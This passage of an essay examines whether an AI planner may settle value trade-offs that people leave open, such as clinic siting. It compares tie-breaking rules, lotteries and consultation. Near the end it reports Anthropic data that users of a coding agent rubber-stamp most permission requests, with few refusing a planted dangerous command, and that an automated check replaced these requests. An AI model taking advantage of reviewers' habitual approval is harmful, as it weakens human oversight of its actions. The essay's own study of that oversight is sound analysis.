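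Goodman makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it from their choices. In a hard choice, Goodman argues, there may be nothing to learn yet, because a person partly settles what she values by choosing. He cites psychologists who found that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The same person can rank two things one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when putting a price on each. If he is right, an AI that tried to predict the board's decision on X and Y from its past votes would be guessing at a preference the board had not yet formed.

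Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. He cites a survey that found more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and a proof that some common conditions can't generally be met at once, even approximately. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An algorithm that hires exactly the qualified applicants treats every qualified applicant alike, but it hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To hire equal shares of each, it would have to reject qualified men or hire unqualified women. Goodman concludes that the competing definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one of them. An AI system can then apply the one they choose.

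Conflict between two definitions doesn't establish parity, because one may still be clearly better for the job, as Z is better than U. The point about numbers is sound for a planner with a single score, but a planner that holds a range of weights can represent the gap between X and Y and then pick one at random. Goodman's argument therefore limits what a pick can mean, but doesn't show that a machine can't make one. His case against delegation has to rest on his claim that people ought to make such commitments themselves.

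Wang criticises Goodman and Chang for saying too little about actual technology. Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means. Goodman covers two branches of machine learning and wrote before the launch of ChatGPT. If someone asks an advanced language model about a hard choice today, it can reply that the choice is hard and explain which option is better in which respect. Wang doesn't count such a reply as identifying a hard choice in his sense, but he thinks a theory of AI and hard choices has to address it.

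He also asks why a machine that chooses for people must find the same choices hard as they do. People have relied on ordinary computer programs for decades without requiring this. In driving or automated trading, a system that handed every hard choice over to people would defeat its purpose, and in a moving car it would be dangerous. This is a good objection to a general duty to halt, but it is weaker for the clinics, where the board can meet before anyone has to act.

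Wang disagrees most deeply with Chang and Goodman about whether AI responds to reasons. A human driver who refuses to take a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian to arrive a little earlier is responding to a reason. A well-designed driving system makes the same choice every time, but in Wang's view it doesn't respond to reasons, because it has no intentions. He therefore thinks it unhelpful to test AI against a definition of hard choices as ones where reasons run out. However, his objection also supports part of Chang's conclusion. If machines don't respond to reasons, they can hardly create one by committing themselves, so any commitment in the clinic case would have to come from people.

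### Picking a plan and forming a preference

Wang's own doubt about machine choice is what he calls the resolution problem. Resolving a hard choice, in his sense, means going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might think about what kind of son and citizen he wants to be, decide that the war comes first, and from then on prefer to fight. A coin toss would also settle what he does, but he would still have no preference.

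People can settle a hard choice because they can reconsider their aims and reorder their priorities. Whether an AI system finds a choice hard depends on its objectives, so it would have to change them to find the choice easy. Wang argues that no known technology lets a system change its objectives as people do. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but only within a larger framework that people define and that serves the designers' purposes. Wang treats this limit as a fact about current technology and doesn't try to prove it. A language model can produce pages of deliberation that end with a verdict for X, but he would call that playing the part of a decision-maker.

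For the clinics, a planner that could resolve the choice by changing the weights might be worse than one that could only pick a plan arbitrarily. Suppose the planner narrowed the range of town weights from 0.40–0.60 to 0.51–0.60. X would then beat every other plan, but the planner would have decided for everyone in the district that a town point counts for more than a countryside point. The new range would also apply when the authority next compared sites for ambulance stations. A coin toss between X and Y would affect only the clinics and leave the authority's range unchanged.

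Wang raises similar worries about building machines that could resolve hard choices. A system that can revise its objectives may revise them into something people don't want. It would only need to revise them within bounds, which is less than full autonomy, but he thinks the two may be hard to separate. People already struggle to explain AI systems' decisions, and shifting objectives would make this harder. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs between values themselves, even if a machine could.

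Wang's argument for building machines that resolve hard choices themselves is conditional. The alternatives he sees are to defer to a person or to pick arbitrarily. There may be cases where neither works, because there is no time to ask a person and the matter is too serious for a coin toss. Accountability might be another reason to build such machines. Randomising breaks the causal link between a system's internal state and what it does, so it partly releases the system from responsibility. If an AI system should ever be accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve the choice itself. Wang admits that this is a big "if", because most philosophers seem sceptical that AI systems can be accountable. He leaves open whether such machines should be built on balance.

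The accountability argument gives the health authority little reason to let the planner choose, because the authority can take responsibility for the clinics itself. Even if the planner had truly come to prefer X, the authority would still have to explain why residents should live by that preference.

### Whether authorisation is enough

A decision can be reasonable on its merits and still be illegitimate because whoever made it had no right to. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) describes how a choice among acceptable options can become just. He imagines people first agreeing on principles of justice, then choosing a constitution, then passing laws, which judges and officials apply to particular cases. Decisions at each stage limit what people may do at later ones.

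Rawls accepts that this test often fails to select a single law or policy, especially on social and economic questions. He calls the options within the permitted range equally just, meaning only that people could choose any of them consistently with the theory. Options can be equally just in this sense without being equal in value, so the term can apply to plans like X and Y. When the test permits several options, Rawls relies on what he calls quasi-pure procedural justice, under which a law is just if it lies within the permitted range and the legislature has in fact enacted it in ways that a just constitution authorises.

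The health authority would have to use this structure without the rest of Rawls's theory. Rawls rejects adding up welfare across people, and his principle for economic policy puts the long-term prospects of the worst off first. If the points measure how well off each group is overall, that principle would favour Y, because every other remaining plan leaves its worse-off group with fewer than 60 points. But the structure fits an open choice well, since the range of weights eliminates U and V, and an authorised decision then selects from X, Y, Z and T.

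If a software supplier's default setting selects Y, the plan is within the range, but nobody with the right to adopt it has done so. Rawls's second condition fails, even though the same plan would have been just if the proper body had chosen it. The argument that a pick wrongs nobody falls short here because it covers only the first condition.

Suppose instead that the legislature passes a law allowing the authority's planner to choose among the remaining plans. Rawls's two conditions don't require a human to make the final choice. An elected body has decided who chooses and within what limits, as it does when it delegates a decision to a public agency. So his argument doesn't exclude an authorised AI.

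A legislature can authorise an AI system to settle open choices only within limits. Rawls compares the political process to a machine that makes social decisions when people feed in the views of representatives and their constituents, and he holds that some designs for it are more just than others. A just design has to protect equal political rights. If the legislature handed every open choice to an AI system once and for all, it could claim to have authorised each result, but citizens' views would no longer play any part in those decisions. Rawls doesn't discuss such a case, but such a transfer would be hard to reconcile with equal political rights.

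Even under a narrower law, the planner would be making the kind of choice that Rawls assigns to the legislature. Officials at his last stage apply rules to cases, but a planner choosing among X, Y, Z and T has already applied every rule it has. The authority could address this worry by having its board adopt or reject the planner's choice, though the vote would add something only if the board were willing and able to reject it.

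Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social choice, nondeterminacy and public reasoning*, ask for more than a valid authorisation. They discuss choices that independent criteria fail to settle. Such criteria include religious freedom and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Herlitz and Sadek think these criteria can eliminate some options but can't be the basis for a reasonable choice among the rest. They argue that society has to deliberate in public to generate new reasons that can rank the remaining options. This gives the attitudes of the people affected a role without making the criteria irrelevant.

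In the clinics case, people at a public meeting might learn that villagers drive a long way because the last bus leaves at four. That is a new fact, and it belongs with the earlier check on whether better information would narrow the range. Residents would create a new reason if they agreed on an aim, such as that no village should be more than half an hour from a doctor. That aim might favour Z over X even though no welfare estimate had changed.

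This is a stronger challenge to letting an AI choose than Rawls's, because choosing X at random adds nothing to the case for X. Authorising the AI would meet the requirement only in part. Residents could debate and agree to let the AI planner choose, perhaps because they want the clinics open by winter. Their agreement would be a new reason to accept whatever the planner chose, but it wouldn't rank X above Y, which is what Herlitz and Sadek want deliberation to do.

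However, their demand for deliberation is hard to meet every time. Deliberation may end with the two sides as far apart as before, and the authority will still need a plan. Planners also can't hold a deliberation over every small open choice. Deliberation seems most reasonable to expect when the stakes are high and there is time, or when people are deciding which choices to delegate.

### How legitimate people find decisions by AI

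People's acceptance of a decision-maker is separate from its right to decide. Researchers usually measure acceptance in terms of three kinds of legitimacy: input legitimacy (whether citizens can influence the decision), throughput legitimacy (whether the procedure is fair and transparent) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good).

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early experiment that asked 572 people about decisions by EU politicians alone, by AI-based systems alone, and by both together. Participants rated the existing arrangement, politicians alone, as the most open to citizens' influence. The study found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in how fair people thought the procedure was or how well they expected it to achieve its goal.

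A larger experiment on a local dispute had much the same result. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 German citizens about choosing sites for wind turbines. This decision resembles the clinic case because nearby residents bear most of the burden while everyone gets the electricity. Some participants read about a decision made by people alone, and others about one made by people with AI support. Participants rated the purely human decision slightly higher on input legitimacy. The researchers detected no difference on the other two measures, and presenting energy supply as a security threat made no significant difference either.

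That result supports letting an AI help prepare the decision but not letting it decide, since the experiment had no version in which the AI chose alone. The result may also be a poor guide to opinion today, because participants probably gave their answers before January 2024, when the journal received the paper. Lünich and colleagues also cite a German survey in which only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions.

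People don't always prefer a human, though. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found that over 60% of participants in an online experiment on redistributive decisions would rather have an algorithm decide than a person. Worries about human bias didn't explain this preference, and participants still viewed human decisions more favourably. The result may differ from those of the political studies partly because an algorithm in an online experiment doesn't take a decision away from an elected body. A planner that chose the clinics would take over a decision from the board.

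These experiments compare decision-makers, but they don't test whether people become more willing to let an AI choose once they learn that none of the remaining options is better than the others. That would be the most useful thing for the health authority to know. Residents might object less because no option would be a mistake, or they might object more because the choice is purely one of values.

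Adding a person to the process may not be enough to win acceptance. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge those who step in when an algorithm decides. Of the features they examined, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was. Judgments of ability and honesty then affected whether the process seemed fair. So residents may care a good deal about who reviews the planner's pick for the authority.

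The authority might also hope to reassure residents by having the AI gather their opinions from social media before it chooses. Lünich and colleagues report that such indirect participation did not raise input legitimacy in earlier studies. They add that people find decisions less legitimate when the data come from the internet at large than when they were collected for the purpose.

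## Settling the choice by a rule fixed in advance

If the authority doesn't want its planner to choose, and can't call a meeting every time the planner finds a gap, it can adopt a tie-breaking rule in advance. The planner can then apply the rule immediately, and residents can read it beforehand and work out what it would do. Any rule except a lottery also gives two districts with the same scores the same plan, so the authority never runs X in one and Z in the other, the combination that left the countryside 11 points worse off with no benefit in return.

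In *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, the philosopher Anders Herlitz (2016) argues that when the principle of allocating by need doesn't settle whose need is greater, a health service can add further principles, impose a determinate answer, or empower decision-makers. Empowering decision-makers refers the choice to people. A secondary criterion, such as cost, adds a principle, and a rule that works from the range of weights imposes an answer, but a lottery does neither of these.

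### Rules that work from the range of weights

The simplest rule is to choose the plan that scores best at the midpoint of the range, a town weight of 0.5. That is Y, with 60 points against 59.5 for X, 59 for T and 55 for Z. Another rule is to choose the plan that is best over the largest share of the range. This selects X, which is best over 47% of the range, against 39% for Y and 14% for Z. A more cautious rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best plan. This selects T, which is never more than 6.6 points behind, against 7.6 for Y, 10.6 for X and 19.6 for Z.

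All three rules sound sensible, but each selects a different plan. A board member who has seen the scores and wants X can get it by proposing to count weights, and nobody could tell from the rule's wording that this was the motive. The authority would do better to choose its rule before anyone draws up the plans.

The midpoint depends on the ends of the range, and nobody can justify exact values for those. Raising the high end from 0.60 to 0.62 leaves the same four plans open but moves the midpoint to 0.51, where X beats Y by 0.31 points.

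A less visible problem with counting weights is that the result can depend on the units used to measure welfare. Suppose the authority measures countryside welfare in units that make its numbers 1.2 times as large, so that Y gives the countryside 72 points instead of 60, but keeps the range of weights at 0.4 to 0.6. Y is now best over 39% of the range, Z over 37% and X over 24%, so the rule picks Y instead of X. This happens because each countryside point now stands for less welfare, so keeping the old weights makes the countryside count for a fifth more. If the authority converts the range along with the scores, X wins again, with 46%. But welfare has no natural unit, and a board that settled on "0.4 to 0.6" without thinking hard about the survey's scale may not know which units it meant the range for.

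Even with careful conversion, the result depends on whether the authority states the range as town weights or as exchange rates, which it can write either way round. The probabilities in Eckersley's rule have the same problem.

| How the authority states the range | X best | Y best | Z best | Best under most weights | Best at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town weight, 0.4 to 0.6 | 47% | 39% | 14% | X | Y |
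| Town weight, 0.4 to 0.6, countryside scores times 1.2 | 24% | 39% | 37% | Y | Y |
| Countryside points per town point, 2/3 to 1.5 | 57% | 33% | 10% | X | X |
| Town points per countryside point, 2/3 to 1.5 | 37% | 43% | 20% | Y | Y |

Every row except the one with the enlarged countryside scores describes the same admissible weights, yet the winner changes under both rules. A rule that counts weights gives equal importance to equal stretches of the range, and which stretches are equal depends on how someone chose to express the range.

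Using the geometric mean of the exchange rates (the square root of the product of the lowest and highest) repairs the midpoint rule. This mean is one for one whichever way round the authority writes the rates, and at that rate Y wins. But the board could agree only on a range, and this rule picks an exact rate, at which a town point and a countryside point count the same. That is a value judgement, and residents can fairly ask who made it.

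### Drawing lots

A lottery seems to avoid that judgement. In *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) defend lotteries when patients tie on a health service's main criteria. They argue that giving each patient an equal chance expresses impartiality and keeps discrimination out of the choice. They also cite the philosopher John Broome's view that a lottery reduces unfairness by giving everyone a "surrogate satisfaction", a chance at the good in place of the good itself.

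These reasons are strongest when people have equal claims, as two patients may have when they need the same liver equally badly. The town and the countryside may not have equal claims, since X and Y are unranked and not equally good. If there is a correct town weight and it is 0.6, the town has the stronger claim, and a coin toss ignores that. Impartiality between the board members is still a reason to toss a coin, because the result doesn't favour the side with the louder speakers or the chair's casting vote.

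A random draw can also do worse on average than one of the options in it. Y gives the town and the countryside 60 points each, so it scores 60 at every weight. An even draw among X, Y, Z and T gives the town 62.25 points on average and the countryside 54.5, and its weighted average never rises above 59.15 within the range. If the authority judges risks by their averages, Y therefore beats the draw at every admissible weight. A draw among X, Y and Z looks worse still, because it gives the town the same average as Y but the countryside only 56.3. A coin toss between X and Y alone avoids this problem, with averages of 80 for the town and 39.5 for the countryside.

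So the authority has to test a lottery as it would any other plan. Someone who agrees with Broome could reply that the chance has value that the averages leave out. But Y gives both groups 60 points, so it's hard to see what unfairness the draw would make up for.

Repeated draws can do more damage. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a person who pays a small sum for a trade and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that someone who systematically chooses at random between options they can't compare may suffer a chain of such losses, and that deliberately selecting one of the options avoids them.

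An authority that replaced Z with X one year and X with U the next would suffer such a loss. If it decided each replacement by a coin toss, the chance of this would be one in four.

According to *Randomization vs. selection*, tossing a coin between equally good plans has no such drawback. If two plans are equally good, any plan worse than one is also worse than the other, so a series of tosses between equally good plans could not lead to a worse one.

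This counts against holding a new draw every year, but not against a single draw whose result stands. A lottery rule therefore has to specify how long the result of each draw applies.

Many people will dislike the draw anyway. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, report several experiments in which people agreed that no decisive argument favoured either alternative but still strongly opposed a coin toss, above all in matters of life and death. This may be because a lottery gives the losers no reason for the result. If the coin selects X over Y, a countryside resident loses 41 points, and the authority has nothing to tell her in favour of X. If residents agreed to the draw beforehand, it can tell her that the countryside had the same chance as the town and that nobody rigged the coin. That is a reason to put up with X, which may be all she can reasonably ask for when the plans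 are unranked. The midpoint rule offers a bit more, because when it selects Y, the authority can give a disappointed town resident a reason that he can examine and dispute, namely that a point counts the same wherever one lives.

### Adding a secondary criterion

A secondary criterion, such as choosing the cheapest of the undominated plans, also gives the losers a reason for the outcome. Such tie-breakers are common in health care. Jølstad and Gustavsson cite a survey of 26 American state guidelines for the COVID-19 pandemic, about half of which included tie-breakers. At least three American standards for rationing ventilators used age, on the ground that younger patients had not yet lived through the various stages of life.

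Jølstad and Gustavsson think this is a mistake. They ask why age should matter when two patients are tied but not even a little when they aren't, and how it can outweigh the case for a lottery if any difference in the main criteria outweighs it. They add that a consideration meant to have minimal weight ends up deciding every tie. Ties would hardly ever occur with a finely graded measure of healthy years. But Australian pandemic guidelines sorted patients into only two groups, high and low priority, so a tie-breaker such as previous disadvantage could settle many cases.

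An authority with a range of weights is closer to the Australian case. If it settles every open choice by cost, it can end up choosing between X and Z on cost even though they are 19.6 points apart at one end of the range.

Jølstad and Gustavsson conclude that every factor of value belongs among the main criteria and that lotteries should settle any remaining ties. That works for real ties, but in an open choice, moving cost into the main criteria would require a weight for money, and the board would probably agree only on another range of weights. A lottery is also less attractive here because Y is better than an even draw among all four plans. A secondary criterion therefore deserves more consideration than they give it.

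The main defect of a fixed rule is that it can make choices inconsistent. In *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, Herlitz (2019) shows that methods that apply the main criteria first, and a secondary one if those fail to determine a best option, risk violating Basic Contraction Consistency. Roughly, this condition requires that if you choose an option from a list, you still choose it after someone removes an option you rejected.

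Choosing the cheapest undominated plan can violate this condition, as the clinics example shows. Suppose Y, T and V have fallen through, leaving U, which costs 3 million a year, X, which costs 4 million, and Z, which costs 5 million. Z beats U throughout the range, so U is dominated, and the authority chooses X because it is cheaper than Z. Then the site for Z falls through as well. X doesn't beat U throughout the range, so U is now undominated and is the cheapest plan left. The authority switches from X to U because it has lost a plan it wasn't going to use.

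The problem is that the authority's preferences form a circle when it compares the plans two at a time. It prefers X to Z on cost, U to X on cost, and Z to U on welfare. In *Nondeterminacy and reasonable choice*, Herlitz (2022) finds that some ways of choosing when the criteria don't settle the matter violate the requirement to avoid such circles, while others cause problems over a series of choices.

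His 2019 paper suggests restricting which secondary criteria are permissible, using one theory of vague words as a model. On that theory, people may draw the line for "tall" in many places, but no acceptable line counts a man as tall and a taller man as not tall. For the clinics, the restriction would let a secondary criterion rank pairs that the weights leave open but not reverse pairs that they settle. Cost fails because it ranks U above Z, which reverses a settled pair. If a criterion ranks all the plans and respects every settled pair, its top-ranked plan is never one that the first step eliminates, and removing a plan that was not chosen does not change the choice.

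Even a rule that seems harmless can violate this restriction. For example, a rule that favours the plan giving most to its worse-off group ranks V, which gives each group 50 points, above T, which gives the countryside 49, even though T beats V at every admissible weight. Choosing the best plan at one fixed weight inside the range, such as 0.5, satisfies the restriction.

The rule that counts weights has the same inconsistency, even without cost figures. Removing Z from the list of four plans makes Y the best plan over 53% of the range, so Y replaces X as the winner. The rule that minimises the largest shortfall switches from T to Y if X is removed. Under either rule, whoever controls the list can change the winner by removing a losing plan.

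### A tie-breaker in simulated kidney exchanges

In a kidney exchange, a tie-breaker can decide who gets a kidney. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor enter the exchange, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie for the most. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case in which either of two patients with blood type B could swap with the same third pair, but not both. Which patient the standard algorithm picks depends on details of the software, so a system with no declared tie-breaker still breaks ties, but in a way nobody deliberately chose.

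"Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values" describes an explicit rule for prioritising patients. An online survey asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider, and they most often named age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. A statistical model turned these choices into a score $p$ for each of the eight profiles, with $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$ as the chance that people choose patient $i$ over patient $j$. The healthy young patient who rarely drank scored 1, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored about 0.003.

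Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. They had not asked people whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so they had no basis for letting the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm runs twice. The first run treats all patients alike and finds the largest number it can match. The second run chooses the set with the highest total score from those that match at least that many patients.

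They then simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times over. Both versions of the algorithm matched about 61.7% of the pairs. The standard version matched patients with every profile at about that rate, but the version with the tie-breaker matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as patients with the worst. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The results barely changed when Freedman and colleagues kept the profiles in the same order but replaced their scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, which shows that the results depended almost entirely on the order.

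This supports the worry about minimal considerations having decisive weight. Using survey scores to "break ties" had very little effect on the number of transplants but a large effect on who received them. A committee told only that the scores would break ties might well not have expected the second effect. The result comes from a simulation in which half of all matches were assumed to fail before surgery, but Freedman and colleagues expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges. They don't recommend using these particular scores, since the online participants may not represent the public. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any real ones.

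The kidney case is easier than the clinic case in one respect, because every set of swaps has a definite number of transplants. The main criterion can therefore compare any two sets, though some may tie, and a secondary ranking can't produce a cycle like the one that cost produced among U, X and Z.

### One referral for many cases

When a body with the right to decide adopts a tie-breaker, the authority still asks people, but only once instead of every time several options remain open.

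In Wang's example of liver allocation, one candidate rule ranks patients across the whole United States by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once somebody has set the penalty, the software ranks the patients for each liver that arrives. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides, for every patient on the list, how much fairness between regions is worth compared with longer journeys and perhaps more deaths.

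A board that adopts the midpoint rule with a one-for-one exchange rate has likewise decided how much a town point counts. If it had the right to decide this for one set of clinics, it's hard to see why it would lose that right by deciding for twenty sets. The rule also meets Rawls's condition that an authorised body enact the choice.

Herlitz (2023) sets a higher standard in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, adapting Chang's idea that people can create reasons by committing themselves. It would be dictatorial for one person to do this for a whole society, so he proposes that societies commit themselves collectively, for example to solidarity with the weak or to rewarding merit. Such a commitment sets a precedent for later hard cases, but it can only select among options that the main criteria leave open. Citizens have to make it "knowingly and purposefully"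 through liberal-democratic institutions, after a public debate, and voting in a general election isn't enough. He says no society has made such commitments yet.

If every tie-breaker had to meet that standard, the authority could never adopt one. The standard seems too high for clinic plans, where a vote by a board that answers to an elected body should be enough. But I would still require that people know what they are committing to.

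 The knowledge it calls for is within any board's reach.

The drawback of deciding in advance is that the board doesn't yet know the particulars. A vote on a rule two years early can't produce the new reasons that Herlitz and Sadek hope for from public deliberation, though a meeting about the actual clinics might. But this ignorance also helps, because a member who doesn't know which district will gain can't pick a rule to favour her own.

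Before the board votes, it has to know that the rule settles questions of value. A line in the technical specification about "default handling of ties" would hide that. The board also needs to know how often the planner will use the rule and how much the plans will differ when it does. It can find out by running the rule on past decisions, much as Freedman and colleagues ran theirs on simulated patients.

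The same trial would show who keeps losing. Herlitz warns that repeatedly applying an unjustified complete standard can build discrimination into an institution, even if nobody can predict which group will suffer. If ten districts had the same scores as this one, counting weights would select X in all ten, and the countryside would get 41 points less in each than under Y. A board might then still accept the rule, or it might limit how many times in a row one group can lose. During the trial, it can also check whether the winner changes when it rescores one group's welfare, restates the range or removes losing plans.

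The board also has to decide what happens when the range moves. Suppose next year's survey narrows it to 0.48–0.58. The midpoint is now 0.53, and X replaces Y. That is the right result if the board adopted the rule because it wanted the middle of whatever weights were defensible. If it wanted both groups to count equally, the planner should stay at 0.5 and keep Y. "Use the midpoint" fits either intention, so the board needs to write down which one it had.

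## What asking people costs, and when it is worth it

The board can ask residents about the actual clinics instead of relying on a rule. But asking takes time, and patients have to make do with their current service until the residents answer.

### The price of a week's delay

Suppose the clinic programme lasts 100 weeks and the present service gives each group 40 points a week. If the authority starts Y at once, it gets 60 points a week at any town weight, or 6,000 over the programme. If it spends $t$ weeks asking people and then adopts a plan that scores $S$, it gets $40t + S(100 - t)$. Waiting does better than starting Y at once if

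$$t < 100 \times \frac{S - 60}{S - 40}.$$

At a town weight of 0.6, the best plan is X, with a score of 67.6, and waiting for an answer is worthwhile if it comes within 27.5 weeks. At 0.4, the best plan is Z, with a score of 62, and the answer has to come within 9.1 weeks. Between about 0.429 and 0.506, Y is already the best plan, so waiting only delays it and loses 20 points a week.

| Weeks of waiting | Gain over starting Y at once, $w$ = 0.4 | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 0.6 |
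|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +112 | −80 | +650 |
| 12 | −64 | −240 | +429 |
| 30 | −460 | −600 | −68 |

If asking takes more than 27.5 weeks, "wait and ask" is worse than "Y now" at every admissible weight. With a shorter delay, neither option ranks above the other, so whether to ask is also an open choice. A planner that delays everything for three months to consult people has made that choice without asking anyone.

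Even these limits are too long unless people are certain to choose the plan that is best at the correct weight. A board member might be sure that the weight is 0.6 but think X has only an even chance of beating Y in the vote. She should then expect the chosen plan to be worth 63.8 points on average, and her limit falls from 27.5 weeks to 16. If there is no correct weight, the limits show only how long someone who favours a particular weight could sensibly agree to wait.

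The board might still want a 30-week consultation. Better clinics can't justify one that long, so the reason has to be procedural. The law may require it, or residents may have a right to a hearing before anyone moves their doctor. Those can be good reasons, but the board should know that the consultation would lose at least 68 points and as many as 600, the amount Y provides in ten weeks.

### Starting Y while people decide

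Nearly all of this loss comes from running the old service in the meantime. The authority can avoid it by starting Y on the first day, asking people while Y is running, and switching if they choose another plan. If switching is free and people choose the best plan, the gain over keeping Y for the whole programme is $(S - 60)(100 - t)$, which is never negative. Even an answer in week 30 would allow a gain of 532 points from moving to X at a town weight of 0.6, or 140 from moving to Z at 0.4.

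Y is a good plan to start with because it gives both groups 20 points a week more than they have now. Starting X would cut the countryside from 40 points to 19, and starting Z would cut the town from 40 to 20. T also improves on the present service for both groups, so the authority could start that instead. A temporary plan is easier to justify to people who haven't yet been consulted if it leaves neither group worse off, but that doesn't make Y or T the right final choice.

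Switching usually causes some loss. Suppose each group drops back to 40 points a week while the authority moves staff and equipment. If the answer comes in week 30, moving to Z is worth it only if the changeover takes less than 6.4 weeks, even for someone certain that the town weight is 0.4. For a move to X, with a town weight of 0.6, the limit is 19.3 weeks. A changeover makes starting with a temporary option less attractive when the answer will come soon. If the changeover takes four weeks, someone who expects X to win should prefer to start with Y only if the answer will take more than about five and a half weeks.

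Some commitments remove the chance to switch. If the authority signs a 100-week lease on the buildings for Y, it has chosen Y, whatever it tells residents about the consultation. People getting used to a plan can also make switching harder. Choosing X before anything starts would take 21 points a week from the countryside. Switching to X after 30 weeks of Y would take 41, from patients who have by then registered with a new doctor. The scores of X and Y would be the same as before, but the board would find it harder to vote for X.

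The authority can limit this by using short leases and borrowed buildings, and by announcing the date of its decision. If every plan needs the same new booking system, it can install that first and leave the clinics as they are. If it can't keep the choice open, the temporary plan is in effect the final one, and the board should decide on it as such.

### Whether decisions wear people out

Asking also takes up the attention of the people who answer. A common worry is decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. If the effect were large, the twentieth item on the board's agenda would get a worse decision than the first, and the authority would have some reason to leave more decisions to its planner.

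The most famous evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after a food break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011).

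Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that that pattern shows fatigue only if the order of cases was unrelated to the breaks. If weaker cases tended to come up just before lunch, the share of favourable rulings would fall even if the judges never tired. The original researchers ran new analyses and stood by their conclusion.

Judges who plan their breaks could produce the same pattern, even without hunger or a particular order of cases. Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that favourable rulings may take longer than unfavourable ones. If a judge stops for a break instead of starting a case that looks long, the last rulings before the break will mostly be short refusals. Glöckner (2023), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated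 the size of the effect. The simulation of a judge who plans ahead in this way produced an effect about as large as the original.

In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou notes that writers on AI in law cite the parole study's hungry judges to defend automated decision aids against concerns about bias, and objects that the effect itself is doubtful. An authority that let its planner choose the clinics because boards get tired would be relying on the same weak evidence.

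*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a much better test. It covers 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-level scale. A journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before the researchers had access to the data, so they couldn't search for a pattern and then call it fatigue.

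Andersson and colleagues compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift. While the shifts overlapped, both groups took calls from the same queue in a nearly random order. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled 4. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks in busy stretches of work. They expected tired nurses to give higher ratings, as the safe choice, and to rely more often on their own usual rating for that type of call.

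Neither happened. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. The researchers had designed the study to detect an effect half as large as one found at an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% during a half-day shift.

A researcher could easily have attributed one pattern in the same data to fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably due to a change in who calls, for example because ordinary clinics have closed.

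Their result doesn't rule out fatigue in other settings. It comes from one organisation whose nurses had software to guide them, and the researchers inferred tiredness from time at work instead of asking about it. A board that argues about town weights for six hours also does a different job from a nurse who takes calls averaging under eight minutes. But the authority has little reason to limit its questions for fear that fatigue will make the later answers careless.

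How much people must handle at once may matter more than how long they have worked. A working paper by Handel, an economist at Berkeley, reports that emergency physicians admitted 28% more patients of the same kind when their mental load was heaviest than when it was lightest. Under the heaviest load, they also ordered more of the common tests and fewer of the targeted ones. For the board, this suggests keeping each question small enough that nobody has to consider six plans and three districts at once.

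### Approving by habit

A different problem arises when people answer the same kind of question repeatedly and almost always say yes. They can stop reading the questions even when they aren't tired. Rest would do little to fix this, although Anthropic, an AI company, calls it "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. So the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50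 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. Even so, these caveats probably don't fully explain a refusal rate as low as 5%.

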